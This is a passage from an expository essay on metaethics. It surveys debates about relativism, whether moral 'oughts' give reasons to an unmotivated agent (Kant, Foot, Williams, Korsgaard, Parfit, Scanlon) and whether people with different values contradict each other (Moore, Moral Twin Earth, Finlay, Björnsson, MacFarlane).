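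Woods thinks the objections to Blackburn and Gibbard are not conclusive, since it may be a basic fact that some attitudes clash. This seems reasonable for disapproval and tolerance, because no one has a compelling explanation of why inconsistent beliefs clash either. Expressivists can therefore account for the argument about the lying brother if they accept one conflict between attitudes as unexplained. They have not yet shown that they can do the same for the rest of the language.

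### Is this relativism after all?

Ann disapproves of torture and Bo tolerates it. If moral claims only express attitudes, their attitudes may seem to have equal standing, and expressivists may seem to be relativists without admitting it.

Blackburn calls relativism a mirage. Suppose he thinks people ought to give a tenth of their income to charity and someone else thinks they need not. A relativist who says both are right has avoided deciding whether people ought to give, rather than found a neutral position. By minimalism, calling both claims true would mean both condemning stinginess and tolerating it. The claim that Ann's attitude is no better than Bo's is not neutral either, because "better" is a moral word here. Ann can reject the claim because she thinks an attitude that tolerates torture is worse than one that condemns it.

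Asking where the attitudes came from does not help the relativist. In *Truth*, Blackburn imagines that he opposes foxhunting and someone called Genghis approves of it. They could not decide whose upbringing was the one to be proud of without deciding about foxhunting. Ayer had made a similar point about comparing systems of value, but he took it to show that no further argument was possible, while Blackburn takes it to show that the relativist has no standpoint outside the moral dispute.

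Realists can answer that Bo could make the same speech. Streumer states their complaint using a distinction from MacFarlane. Ann's and Bo's claims cannot both be accurate if we assess both from Ann's perspective, or both from Bo's. But realists will say that expressivists have not ruled out that both are accurate when we assess each from its speaker's perspective. Streumer thinks the same is true of relativists. He also argues that if Blackburn's moves work, they can be copied by a relativist who thinks that "wrong" means "disapproved of by whoever is assessing the claim". A realist may take this as evidence that the moves do not work for anyone.

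Blackburn's reply succeeds against the charge that expressivists must treat Ann and Bo as equally right. Expressivism doesn't imply this, and what torture does to the prisoners gives Ann a moral reason to deny it. But the realist also wants something that makes Ann's attitude correct independently of every valuer's attitudes, and expressivists cannot provide it. Blackburn thinks this wish is a "hankering after authority" left over from religion, and that people have it because they fear having to choose how to feel and how to live.

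## Whether an "ought" binds a person with no motive to obey it

Blackburn thinks people should stop wanting morality to have more authority than human attitudes can supply. Others think morality does have this further authority, and the hardest test for them is a person with no motive to obey. Bo enjoys torturing prisoners, nobody will punish him, and he would never feel guilty. If Ann tells him that he ought to stop, has she pointed out a reason for him to stop, or only told him that he is breaking a rule?

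### Kant's two claims

Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) gives the classic statement of the view that she has pointed out a reason. Kant begins with imperatives that depend on a purpose, such as the instructions a doctor needs to cure a patient or a poisoner needs to kill one. He thinks it is easy to see why these bind a person who has the purpose, since anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means, so far as reason guides the choice. But the person can escape the instructions by giving up the end.

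Bo cannot escape a moral requirement this way. Kant claims that it applies to Bo whatever he wants, and that reason itself requires him to obey it. A being that always followed reason would need no commands, so Kant holds that no "ought" applies to God.

Kant does not think experience can show that any such requirements exist. A man who refuses to make a lying promise may seem to refuse because lying is wrong, when he secretly fears disgrace. So Kant starts from the concept instead. If an imperative depends on no purpose, he argues, it can demand only that people act on principles they could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises. Kant admits that this shows only what duty would be, and at that point in the book he leaves open whether anyone has duties in this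 sense.

### Foot on etiquette

Foot's example of the guest who must answer a third-person invitation in the third person is part of an argument against moving from Kant's first claim to his second. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Foot adds the example of a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member replies that he is resigning tomorrow and does not care what the club thinks of him. The secretary does not withdraw the "should", yet nobody thinks that a club's rules automatically give everyone a reason to act. So the fact that a moral "should" also applies to people whatever they want does not show that it gives them a reason.

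Kant's followers also say that morality is "binding" or "inescapable", or that we "have to" obey it. Foot looks for an ordinary meaning of these words that would make this true. A man has to go along if stronger men are pulling him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted the job. None of these meanings fits, since morality is supposed to bind even people who face no force or penalty and have agreed to nothing. Foot suspects that people who say they "have to" obey are reporting a feeling that strict moral teaching has left in them. She compares this to feeling as if one is falling without believing that one is moving downwards.

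Foot concludes that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She does not think this threatens morality. Kant feared that people who did not act from duty would act only for their own pleasure, but people also care about justice and the suffering of others, and they work hard to secure justice and relieve suffering. During the siege of Leningrad, Foot says, only the loyalty of its citizens stood between the city and the Germans, and it did not trouble them that reason did not require this loyalty. She would like people to think of themselves as volunteers in the moral cause.

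This argument succeeds against anyone who infers the authority of morality from the way people use "ought", but it doesn't show that morality lacks authority. To show that, Foot also assumes that people act irrationally only when they defeat their own purposes, which Kant would reject.

### Why Foot changed her mind

Foot also came to reject the assumption that reasons depend on desires. Critics had complained that she made the standards of right and wrong objective but reintroduced subjectivity through her account of reasons. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she agrees with them and says she had taken the assumption for granted.

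In a later lecture, *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death for refusing to join the SS. In February 1944 he wrote to his parents that he would rather die than take part in what the SS did. Foot argues that his choice does not count as rational on theories that base reasons only on present desires or on a person's own future happiness, and she considers this a fault in the theories. Here she follows the philosopher Warren Quinn, who asked why practical rationality should matter so much to us if it could recommend disgraceful acts.

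The example is weaker than Foot thinks. The boy wanted to live, but he also had a strong commitment not to take part in murder, and a theory that counts such commitments among a person's motives can explain why he had reason to refuse. A farm boy who lacked that commitment and joined would be a harder case for the theory.

Foot gives a better argument in *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009). She asks him about a young smoker who does not care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years, though he cares about being well dressed at 40. Voorhoeve is tempted to say that the smoker is failing to recognise something he should. Foot replies that it is very hard to find a basis for rationality that includes prudence but leaves out justice and charity. If the smoker has a reason to protect his health despite not caring about it, Bo might have a reason to spare his prisoners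 despite not caring about them.

A critic could object that the smoker is silly only because he will care later, or because deep down he already cares. Voorhoeve also objects that Foot sounds as if she is preaching. Foot replies, "It is preaching!" and adds that some preaching is good.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams defends a more flexible version of the assumption that Foot gave up. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to act. An internal reason is one the person could reach by sound deliberation from motives they already have. An external reason is one the person has regardless of their motives. Williams argues that all reasons for action are internal.

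Williams calls a person's motives their motivational set. It contains desires, but also loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things, and many of these may be unselfish. Not every desire gives its owner a reason. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why, and he has acted rationally given what he believed. But Williams thinks the man had no reason to drink it, because he wanted what was in the bottle only because he falsely believed it was gin. People can also have reasons they don't know about, when they have missed a fact that bears closely on what they want.

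Besides correcting mistakes and finding means to ends, sound deliberation includes working out how to fit several aims together, which of two conflicting aims matters more, or what would make an evening entertaining. People can also imagine an outcome in detail and find that they no longer want it. Williams draws no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. So Bo may have an internal reason to stop even if he sincerely denies it, provided that some such process could lead him from his present motives to stopping.

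If no route exists, Bo has no internal reason. Williams accepts the same result about people's own needs. We say that a sick man has a reason to take his medicine even when he says he doesn't care about his health, but we usually think he must really want to be well. If we became sure that he didn't, and that no deliberation would change this, we could not still say that he had an internal reason.

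Could he still have an external one? Williams takes his example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist. His family know this and do not take back their claim. Williams's argument that they are not stating a genuine reason goes as follows:

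1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain why he did.
2. The family's claim is supposed to be true even while Owen has no motive to enlist. So its truth alone could not explain his enlisting. His coming to believe it might.
3. Once Owen believes that family honour is a reason to enlist, he presumably has some motive to enlist, and so he has an internal reason. To find what is special about an external reason, we must therefore ask how he could come to believe in it.
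4. It is not enough for a moving speech to change his feelings. He must acquire the motive because he comes to believe the claim, and he must come to believe it by considering the matter correctly.
5. So the claim must imply that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would be motivated to enlist, whatever motives he started with.
6. But there is nothing in his present motives for him to deliberate from. If there were, he would have had an internal reason all along.

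One answer is that rational people are disposed to do what they believe they have reason to do, so Owen would become motivated as soon as he believed his family. Williams replies that this only postpones the problem, because we still need to know what Owen would be believing when he believed he had such a reason.

The first and last steps of the argument are both open to question. Julia Markovits rejects step 1 in a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics*, arguing that some reasons cannot motivate the people who have them. In a well-known example of Mark Schroeder's, a man loves successful surprise parties, and one is waiting for him in the next room. This gives him a reason to go in, but he can't act on it, because learning of the party would spoil the surprise. Markovits still thinks reasons depend on motives, though not because every reason must be able to explain an action.

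Step 5 is more doubtful. Williams himself says that the Wingraves almost certainly do not mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to join the army. He thinks this is a problem for people who believe in external reasons, but it could equally mean that he has misdescribed their view.

### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Even if all reasons are internal, everyone might share some of them. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that Williams had not ruled this out. If some principle of reason forbids cruelty, then any rational person could reach a motive against cruelty by deliberating well, and Bo would have an internal reason to stop. Bagley notes in *Properly Proleptic Blame* (2017) that Williams recognised this possibility.

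Korsgaard tries to find such a principle in what it is to be an agent, a being that acts for reasons. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), applied to Bo, is roughly this:

1. Bo can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives him a reason to act.
2. To answer, he needs some description of himself under which he finds his life worth living and his actions worth doing. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity. Bo's might be that of a guard, a father or a loyal friend.
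3. He could give up any one of these identities, but he needs some identity, because he is a reflective being who cannot act without reasons.
4. So when he treats any identity as a source of reasons, he is treating his own humanity, his nature as such a being, as valuable.
5. His prisoners have the same nature, so he must treat their humanity as valuable too.

Step 5 is the hardest to accept. Bo can say that he values his humanity because it is his. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can have reasons that count only for him. But Bo can agree that everyone can understand his reasons without agreeing that everyone shares them.

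Enoch has an objection that would apply even if all five steps worked. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he supposes that certain aims are part of being an agent, so that someone who lacked them would not be an agent and would not, strictly speaking, perform actions. Bo could answer that he is content to be a "shmagent", someone very like an agent but without those aims. If trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, a person who moves the pieces without trying to is not playing chess, but that gives him a reason to try only if he has a reason to play. Similarly, Enoch argues, the aims of agency give Bo reasons only if he has a reason to be an agent, and that reason cannot come from agency itself.

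Korsgaard's defenders reply that people cannot opt out of being agents. When Bo asks why he should be an agent, he is asking for a reason, and only agents do that. Enoch answers that being unable to avoid an aim does not give anyone a reason to pursue it. His answer resembles Foot's complaint that calling morality "inescapable" does not explain why it gives people reasons.

The defenders' reply has some force, since it is unclear what a shmagent could be asking for. But it also limits what they can claim. Bo seems to be an agent, since he plans, chooses and justifies his choices to himself. The aims that everyone who does these things must have are probably too minimal to forbid torture, and Bo seems to lack any aim that would forbid it.

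### Smith's bet on convergence

Michael Smith has a different account of how Bo could have a reason that does not depend on his actual desires. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the view from his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* that beliefs about what is right are beliefs about what we would all want done in a situation if we were fully rational. On this view, if all fully rational people in Bo's position would want not to torture the prisoners, Bo has a reason to stop, however much he now enjoys it.

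Smith contrasts two kinds of moral rationalism, the view that anyone with a moral obligation has a reason to fulfil it. Harman accepts this view but thinks both the obligation and the reason depend on intentions that people share. Kant thinks people have these reasons simply because they are rational agents in a certain situation. Smith agrees with Kant about what people mean when they talk about moral obligations.

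Smith does not claim that an analysis of meaning can show that such reasons exist. They exist only if fully rational people would agree in their desires. Smith is optimistic and thinks we should keep looking for arguments that show they would. If there are no such arguments, he says, moral talk has a false presupposition and error theory is correct. He and Mackie therefore disagree about whether some argument could lead all rational people, whatever their starting points, to want the same things.

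It is hard to see why reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires. Smith suggested in 1994 that rational people try to make their desires more coherent and unified, much as they do with their beliefs, and that this can give them new basic desires and remove old ones. But Gibbard's Caligula already has a coherent and unified set of desires. Smith has to say that Caligula is still making some mistake of reason, and until he can identify that mistake, he can only hope that rational people's desires would converge.

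### Reasons that need no motive

Parfit and T. M. Scanlon hold that Bo can have a reason to stop even if no reasoning from his motives would lead him to stop. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon says that a reason for doing something is a consideration that counts in favour of doing it, and he thinks this idea can't be explained in simpler terms. This gives a direct answer to Williams's challenge. If Owen came to believe his family, he would wrongly believe that family honour counts in favour of enlisting, while Bo, if he came to believe Ann, would rightly believe that his prisoners' pain counts in favour of stopping.

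Williams would find this unclear. But his own account relies on the idea of *sound* deliberation, and calling deliberation sound also evaluates it. Scanlon can fairly say that every account of reasons has to take some idea of this kind for granted.

Scanlon avoids another of Williams's criticisms. Williams thinks that defenders of external reasons want to accuse someone like Bo of irrationality, and that this accusation is "bluff". Scanlon reserves "irrational" for people who fail to respond to what they accept as reasons. Bo accepts no reason to stop, so he need not be irrational. On Scanlon's view, he fails to see a reason to stop, as a person might miss the point of a joke or a poem.

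Parfit's agony argument is an attempt to show that we already believe in reasons of this kind. The version in *On What Matters* (2011) starts with a man who knows that something will cause him agony in the future. He has thought about it carefully and with full information, and he has no desire to avoid it. The agony will not prevent him from getting anything else he wants. Parfit then argues:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
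2. If all reasons depend on the desires that people have now, or would have now after ideal deliberation, this man has no such reason.
3. So not all reasons depend on such desires.

One reply is that the man's desire during the agony gives him a reason now. This may save the general idea that reasons come from desires, but it doesn't save Williams's version, because the later desire isn't in the man's present motivational set and no deliberation would put it there. Williams would have to say that the man has no reason to avoid the agony, just as he says it of the sick man who does not want to be well. He could add, as Street does about future Tuesdays, that such a man is much stranger than the short description suggests, but the result would still be hard to believe.

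The argument concerns a person's own agony, whereas Bo's prisoners are other people, but the reply about later desires makes the two cases more alike. If a desire that Bo does not have yet can give him a reason today, we need an explanation of why a desire that his prisoner has today cannot. The obvious explanation is that Bo's later desires will be his own. Parfit had already argued, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that it is hard to defend a theory that gives a person's future desires the same weight as present ones but gives other people's desires none. This is Foot's argument about the smoker in another form. It is a problem for anyone who thinks that prudence is rational and concern for others is optional, but not for someone who, like Williams, is prepared to treat prudence as optional too.

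### Motives of the judge and motives of the agent

Philosophers use "internalism" both for Williams's view and for the thesis Dreier starts from, that anyone who judges an act wrong has some motive not to do it. The two are about different people. If Ann says that Bo ought to stop, the thesis about judgment concerns Ann's motives, and Williams's view concerns Bo's. Even if Ann's judgment strongly motivates her, that does not help to show whether Bo has a reason to stop.

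Smith shows why the claim about judgment matters by setting out three statements that seem inconsistent:

1. Moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts.
2. Someone who judges that an act is right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief, and no belief guarantees a desire.

Expressivists such as Ayer reject the first claim. Foot rejected the second in 1972 because she thought a person could agree that an act was immoral and not care. John McDowell rejects the third. Smith keeps all three by making the link between judgment and motivation a requirement of reason. On his view, if Ann believes that she would want to help the prisoners were she fully rational, but has no desire to help them, she is irrational in the same way as someone with conflicting beliefs. Her belief does not guarantee the desire, but reason requires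 her to either acquire the desire or drop the belief.

The positions depend on the two claims in different ways:

| Position | Needs judging to motivate the judge? | Needs reasons to depend on the agent's motives? |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivism, as an explanation of moral motivation | Yes | No |
| Dreier's speaker relativism | Yes | No |
| Harman's relativism about inner judgments | No | Yes |
| Joyce's master argument for error theory | No | Yes |
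| Parfit's and Scanlon's realism | No | No, and it must be false |

So of the three views, only Dreier's has a problem with the depressed man who feels no pull to visit his mother, while Harman's and Joyce's have a problem with Parfit's man who is indifferent to his future agony. Expressivists can even agree with Parfit that Bo has a reason to stop, whatever he wants. If Ann says this, Gibbard can take her to be planning to give weight to the prisoners' pain if she were ever in Bo's place, with Bo's desires.

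### Blaming someone who has no reason to stop

If Williams is right and Bo has no reason to stop, Ann can still condemn him. Williams accepts that we can sensibly call a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, among other things, when he lacks a motive we think he should have. Bo's cruelty consists in what he does to his prisoners and why he does it, so his lack of a reason to stop does not make him less cruel. Ann also has her own reasons to stop him.

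If Ann grants that Bo has no reason to stop, she can still call his act morally wrong only if "wrong" does not imply that he has such a reason. Joyce and Smith think that it does, so on their view she must withdraw the word. Foot thought in 1972 that it did not, so on her early view Ann can say that Bo acts wrongly and is a villain, as long as she does not add that he is irrational.

Blame may need more than condemnation, however. Bagley distinguishes colder kinds of blame from blame addressed to an offender, which demands that he recognise what he has done. In Bagley's example, from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*, Henry Wilcox refuses to let his wife's sister Helen, who has had a lover, spend a night in his house, although he once had a mistress himself. His wife, Margaret, seizes his hands and furiously demands that he see the connection. When he accuses her of blackmail, she lets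 go and walks away. She still thinks badly of him, but she has stopped trying to make him recognise what he has done.

Blame addressed to an offender is puzzling if we apply Williams's account of deliberation to the offender. If Henry could not have reasoned soundly from his attitudes to seeing what was wrong, Margaret's demand is futile, and Bagley thinks contempt or rejection makes more sense than anger. If he could have but failed to, he has made a mistake in his thinking, and explaining it to him would be enough. It is not obvious why Margaret should be hostile in either case.

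Williams had suggested part of an answer in a later essay. Many people want the respect of those they respect. When we blame such a person, we tell him that he had a reason to act differently. This may not have been true when he acted, but our blame can help to make it true, because he now sees what people he respects expect of him. Williams calls this kind of blame "proleptic" because it treats something as already true in the hope of making it true. Bagley objects that this could be mere peer pressure, like wearing the school colours to please the star quarterback. Margaret wants Henry to repent because he sees that he was unfair and inhumane, not because he wants her to think well of him.

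Bagley's solution is that a person's values often don't settle what he would conclude. Henry could reason soundly to the view that he had wronged Helen, but also to some other view. Margaret can appeal to the first line of reasoning and fight the second, so it makes sense for her to be both engaged and angry.

Ann can blame Bo in this way if he is like Henry at the start of the scene. Perhaps he is proud of being fair to the other guards and has never settled whether fairness extends to prisoners. If his values are settled and leave the prisoners out, Bagley's account gives Ann no reason to address her anger to him, though she may address it to the other guards or the public, and have him locked up. This holds even if Parfit and Scanlon are right about reasons. Bagley points out that his puzzle does not depend on whether external reasons exist, because blame can reach people only through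 attitudes they have. If Parfit and Scanlon are right, Ann could truly tell Bo that he had a reason to stop, but he would be no more likely to listen than if she had called him cruel.

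## Whether people with different values contradict each other

When Ann says torturing prisoners for fun is wrong and Bo says it is not, they seem to contradict each other, so at most one of them can be right. But suppose Ann means "wrong by my standards" and Bo means "not wrong by mine". Then neither has denied what the other said, and both can be right. Many philosophers think this result refutes any theory on which the meaning of a moral sentence varies with the speaker.

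### Moore and the taste for sugar

In 1912, Moore objected to the view that when people call an action right, they are only saying that they have a certain feeling towards it. On that view, a person who says "This is right" and another who answers "No, it is not" contradict each other no more than two people who say "I like sugar" and "I don't like sugar". Moore thought it plain that people sometimes do deny each other's moral claims, so he rejected the view. Suikkanen points out that, oddly, the view would also allow Bo to answer Ann's claim that torture is wrong by saying, "What you say is true, but torture is not wrong."

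Replacing the speaker's feelings with those of the speaker's society helps only a little. Two people from the same society could then contradict each other, but Ann and Bo could not if they came from different societies.

The objection applies only to relational views on which the standard changes with the speaker, as it does for Dreier. If "wrong" meant "Caesar disapproves of it", Ann and Bo would be disagreeing about whether Caesar disapproves. Finlay's more realistic example of a standard is social harmony. People from different cultures could use "wrong" for whatever damages social harmony and still disagree about what does. Agent relativists also avoid the objection when Ann and Bo discuss something Bo has done, because both claims depend on Bo's standards.

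### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned a similar objection against some moral realists. They had in mind realists who think that rightness is a natural property and that "right" refers to it in much the same way as "water" refers to H2O. The argument, whose opening steps *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) sets out, goes roughly like this:

1. These realists have to explain how "right" comes to refer to one natural property and not another. Suppose they say that it refers to whichever property causally regulates our use of the word, which means roughly the property that leads us to praise some acts and blame others.
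2. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximising happiness. Then our word "right" refers to maximising happiness.
3. Now imagine Twin Earth, where people are very like us and use "right" to guide and praise actions, as we do. But a different property regulates their use of the word, such as respecting certain rights.
4. By the same explanation, their word "right" refers to respecting those rights.
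5. So if we call an act right because it maximises happiness, and they say it is not right because it violates someone's rights, both claims can be true.
6. But we and they seem to disagree about what is right, so the realists' explanation must be mistaken.

"Water" is different, because people who use that sound for some other liquid do not even seem to disagree with us.

According to *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, Horgan and Timmons argued against realists such as Richard Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton. Sean Holland extended the argument to theories that compare values to colours and explain them by how people respond to things. *Moral Kombat* describes a more general version, which applies to any theory in which facts about a particular community determine what its moral words mean. It would apply to Yudkowsky's view if the other community had a different deep standard.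 Moore could say that both communities refer to the same indefinable property, but he would have to explain how they came to do so when they use the word so differently.

Objective moral facts therefore do not guarantee that Ann and Bo contradict each other. There may be an objective fact about what maximises happiness and another about what respects rights, and Ann may be talking about the first while Bo is talking about the second.

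Some realists accept this. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who think realists should say that the two communities only seem to disagree. Dogramaci says something similar about people with radically different values. Jorn Sonderholm argues that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons reply to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

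It is easier to deny that we contradict people on an imaginary planet than to deny that Ann contradicts Bo, who speaks her language and answers her arguments. But the Twin Earth case may also seem like a disagreement because we would conflict over what to do. If people from Twin Earth landed here and we had to decide together whether to violate someone's rights, we would be in conflict whatever our words referred to.

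### Disagreement in attitude

Two people can disagree without holding incompatible beliefs, as long as they have attitudes that cannot both be satisfied. C. L. Stevenson, an American expressivist, called this disagreement in attitude. Finlay, in *Disagreement Lost and Found* (2017), gives the example of two people deciding where to have dinner together. One says, "I like Mexican," and the other says, "No, I like Thai." Neither doubts what the other has said, but they can't both get the dinner they want.

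This made Moore less sure of his own view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he conceded in 1942 that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own. He later returned to his earlier view and said he could not imagine why he had considered giving it up.

Many contextualists have borrowed Stevenson's idea. They can say that Ann and Bo describe torture in compatible ways, but Ann is against it and Bo is not. This explains why they have something to argue about, unlike two people who only report their feelings about sugar.

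It does not yet explain why Ann can tell Bo, "What you said is false," when the person who wants Thai food cannot say that to the person who likes Mexican. Expressivists can answer with minimalism about truth. On this view, Ann's remark just rejects Bo's claim, and so expresses her disapproval of torture again. Contextualists cannot use this answer so easily, because they think Bo has described torture and that his description may be true. For the same reason, they have trouble explaining how Ann can say, "We can't both be right."

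People can also disagree without any clash of motives. Suppose a depressed man thinks he ought to visit his mother but has no motivation to go, and his sister, who doesn't care whether he goes, thinks he has no such duty. They disagree about what he ought to do, though neither of them wants him to go.

### Finlay on leaving the standard unsaid

When a rugby captain tells his team which play they ought to run, he doesn't need to add "in order to win", because they all want to win. In his 2008 paper on error theory, Finlay argues that people can exploit this habit of leaving shared goals unstated. If Ann calls torture wrong without mentioning a standard, she speaks as if Bo shared hers. When she knows he doesn't, she is demanding that he share it. Bo can make the same demand in return. Finlay compares this to a game his family sometimes plays, in which one person says "I'm me" and another replies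 "No, I'm me." The players pretend not to know how "I" works. Finlay thinks people do something similar in moral disputes, but for a serious purpose.

He also thinks disputes between people who know they have different basic standards are rare. Opponents of abortion, for example, often argue that a fetus is an innocent person, because they assume the other side also thinks killing innocent people is wrong. If Ann became convinced that Bo shared none of her relevant values, she might stop arguing with him and call the police.

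This explains well why Ann would speak so bluntly to someone with different standards. But a demand is not a contradiction, because Bo could refuse to adopt Ann's standards and still accept that what she said was true.

A related proposal is that Ann and Bo disagree about how to use the word "wrong", just as two people who can see exactly how much hair a man has may still argue about whether he is "bald". *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) examines the common inference that people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Hare made this inference about a missionary and a cannibal who apply "good" to different things.

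Finlay agrees that people often argue about words, but he does not think this is the moral disagreement philosophers were looking for. Ann cares about what happens to the prisoners, not about vocabulary. She and Bo would also disagree if they had never met and each had only talked to friends. The proposal also makes agreement hard to explain. If Ann condemns torture because it causes suffering and her friend condemns it because it violates rights, they agree that torture is wrong, even though they favour different standards for using the word. Finlay explains this agreement by saying that they have the same attitude to torture.

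Finlay still has to explain why Ann can tell Bo, "What you said is false." In 2010, he and Gunnar Björnsson suggested that Ann is rejecting what Bo's sentence would mean if she said it herself. Finlay no longer thinks this is enough, because if Bo says "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner," Ann can't answer "That's false" just because she doesn't prefer it. He now relies mainly on the idea that people don't notice that the meaning of "ought" varies with the speaker, although everyone notices this about "I". Even philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of "ought" varies in this way. And people often can't tell whether they have different standards or just different beliefs about what a shared standard requires, so they naturally assume they are arguing about a single claim.

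If Finlay is right, Ann makes an understandable mistake when she says that Bo's claim is false or that they can't both be right. This is a real problem for his theory, because the theory is about what people mean, and people seem to mean to contradict each other. Ann's mistake is smaller than the one error theorists attribute to her, though, because her claim about torture can still be true.

### Marmite and a missing cat

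In *Disagreement, correctness, and the evidence for metaethical absolutism* (2015), Björnsson tries to explain in general when people count as disagreeing and when they call each other incorrect. In his first example, Gus and Tibus taste Marmite, a strong yeast spread. Gus says it is tasty and Tibus says it is not. Each is trying to find out whether it suits his own palate, so they are trying to answer different questions. They still disagree, because anyone who agrees with Gus thereby disagrees with Tibus. But many people who dislike Marmite would hesitate to call Gus's claim false.

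In his other main example, Alicia is looking for a cat called Felix. Basil says Felix is likely to be in the orchard, because the birds are there today. Claudia saw Felix heading the other way, so she says, "I think that's wrong." It is natural for her to call Basil's claim wrong, even though he was only trying to work out what was likely on his evidence and may have done that perfectly.

Björnsson explains the difference in two steps. First, people disagree when a hearer who accepts one of their claims has to reject the other. Accepting that Marmite is tasty means expecting to enjoy it, which nobody can do while expecting not to enjoy it. Second, whether people call a claim correct depends on the standard they use for that kind of judgment. People usually have no standard for taste beyond their own palates, but they prefer judgments of likelihood that are based on more of the relevant evidence,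 no matter who has it.

The table compares four cases in which one speaker makes a claim and another denies it. In the first, the speakers are looking from different places.

| Claim | Does agreeing with one speaker mean disagreeing with the other? | If one is correct, must the other be incorrect? | Does it settle the matter to say whose viewpoint each claim fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cathedral is to the left." | No | No | Yes |
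| "Marmite is tasty." | Yes | Only if they share the same tastes | Yes |
| "Felix is likely to be in the orchard." | Yes | Yes, during the search | No, during the search |
| "Torture is wrong." | Yes | Yes, as people usually treat such claims | No |

Moral claims could work like claims about Felix. Accepting Ann's claim might involve being disposed to feel angry with torturers, which doesn't fit with accepting Bo's. If people also hold all moral judgments to one standard, Ann will call Bo's claim false even if he is trying to be right about something different. Saying "We can't both be right" would make sense for the same reason. Björnsson says only that this explanation is possible.

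Basil has good reason to give up his claim when he hears what Claudia saw, because more evidence helps everyone find the cat. Bo may have no similar reason to defer to Ann's standard, which weakens the comparison. Björnsson suggests that people may treat the moral standard as shared because they need to coordinate their attitudes. This would explain why Ann talks as if there were a single standard, but would not show that there is one.

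### One claim and two standards

MacFarlane's truth relativism seems to let Ann say everything she wants to. Bo denies exactly what she asserts, and she can call his claim false without making a linguistic mistake. She can also say that they can't both be right, because no single standard makes both claims true.

But two people can take opposite views of the same claim without disagreeing. In Stojanovic's example, if a claim's truth can change over time, someone who denied in 1926 that a man had landed on the Moon does not disagree with someone who asserts it now. Perhaps the difference between Ann's and Bo's standards keeps them from disagreeing, as the difference in time does here.

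Suikkanen describes a version of this objection that targets centred worlds. If the content of a moral claim is a set of worlds with a moral standard marked in each, then Ann seems to place herself among people whose standard forbids torture, and Bo to place himself among people whose standard permits it. Each can agree that the other is right about that, so again they don't disagree.

MacFarlane can reply that people assess the two kinds of claim differently. We judge the denial from 1926 by how things stood in 1926, but Ann judges Bo's claim by her own standards, not his. This seems to describe correctly how people talk, but it doesn't explain why they assess moral claims this way. The most obvious explanation is that they want others to share their attitudes, so truth relativists may need Stevenson's idea as well.

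### Is "wrong" like "tasty"?

Kölbel's idea of a faultless disagreement, in which neither person has made a mistake, fits Gus and Tibus well but Ann and Bo much less well. The cases differ in at least two ways.

Once Gus and Tibus know which of them enjoys Marmite, they have nothing left to disagree about. But Ann and Bo could agree that torture violates her standards and not his, and she would still think he was wrong about torture.

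People also treat some moral disagreements as a reason to reconsider their own views. Suikkanen notes that this is puzzling if such disagreements are faultless. Tibus's disgust at Marmite gives Gus no reason to doubt that he enjoys it. If Ann is asking only what her own standards forbid, it is unclear why she should reconsider because Bo has different standards. A relativist could say that Bo might point out something important by her own standards, but this would not explain why his disagreement alone should matter.

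Relativists have a better answer to the complaint that Bo is obviously at fault, which is that "faultless" means only that his belief is true by his own standards. Ann's standards condemn torture and probably also people who see nothing wrong with it, so she can say that Bo is at fault for his belief. Disagreements about Marmite are different because few people have standards that condemn anyone for disliking it.

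The idea of faultless moral disagreement is more attractive in harder cases. Stojanovic imagines Saskia, who learns in the fifth month of pregnancy that her child would suffer horribly throughout its life. Two thoughtful people with different values may disagree about whether she ought to continue the pregnancy, and an onlooker might think neither is mistaken. But a realist can reply that the question is very difficult, so reasonable people may get it wrong. "Wrong" may work a little like "tasty" in some disputes, though not in Ann and Bo's.

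### A point about meaning

Moore thought his argument showed that people who call an act right are not just reporting a feeling. He admitted that an act might still be right because someone has a certain feeling about it. His argument only removed one of the main reasons for believing this.

Harman's moral relativism is the view that there is no single true morality. Stojanovic quotes him as saying that it "is not a theory of what people mean by their moral judgements", and points out that it could be true even of people whose language had no moral words. Conversely, the truth of moral sentences might depend on a standard even if only one standard were correct.

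Two people can also contradict each other when neither is right. Suppose one astronomer said that the Earth was absolutely at rest and another said that it was absolutely in motion. They would contradict each other, but both would be wrong, because nothing is absolutely at rest or absolutely in motion. Error theorists think the same can happen when Ann says that torture is wrong and Bo says that it is morally permissible.

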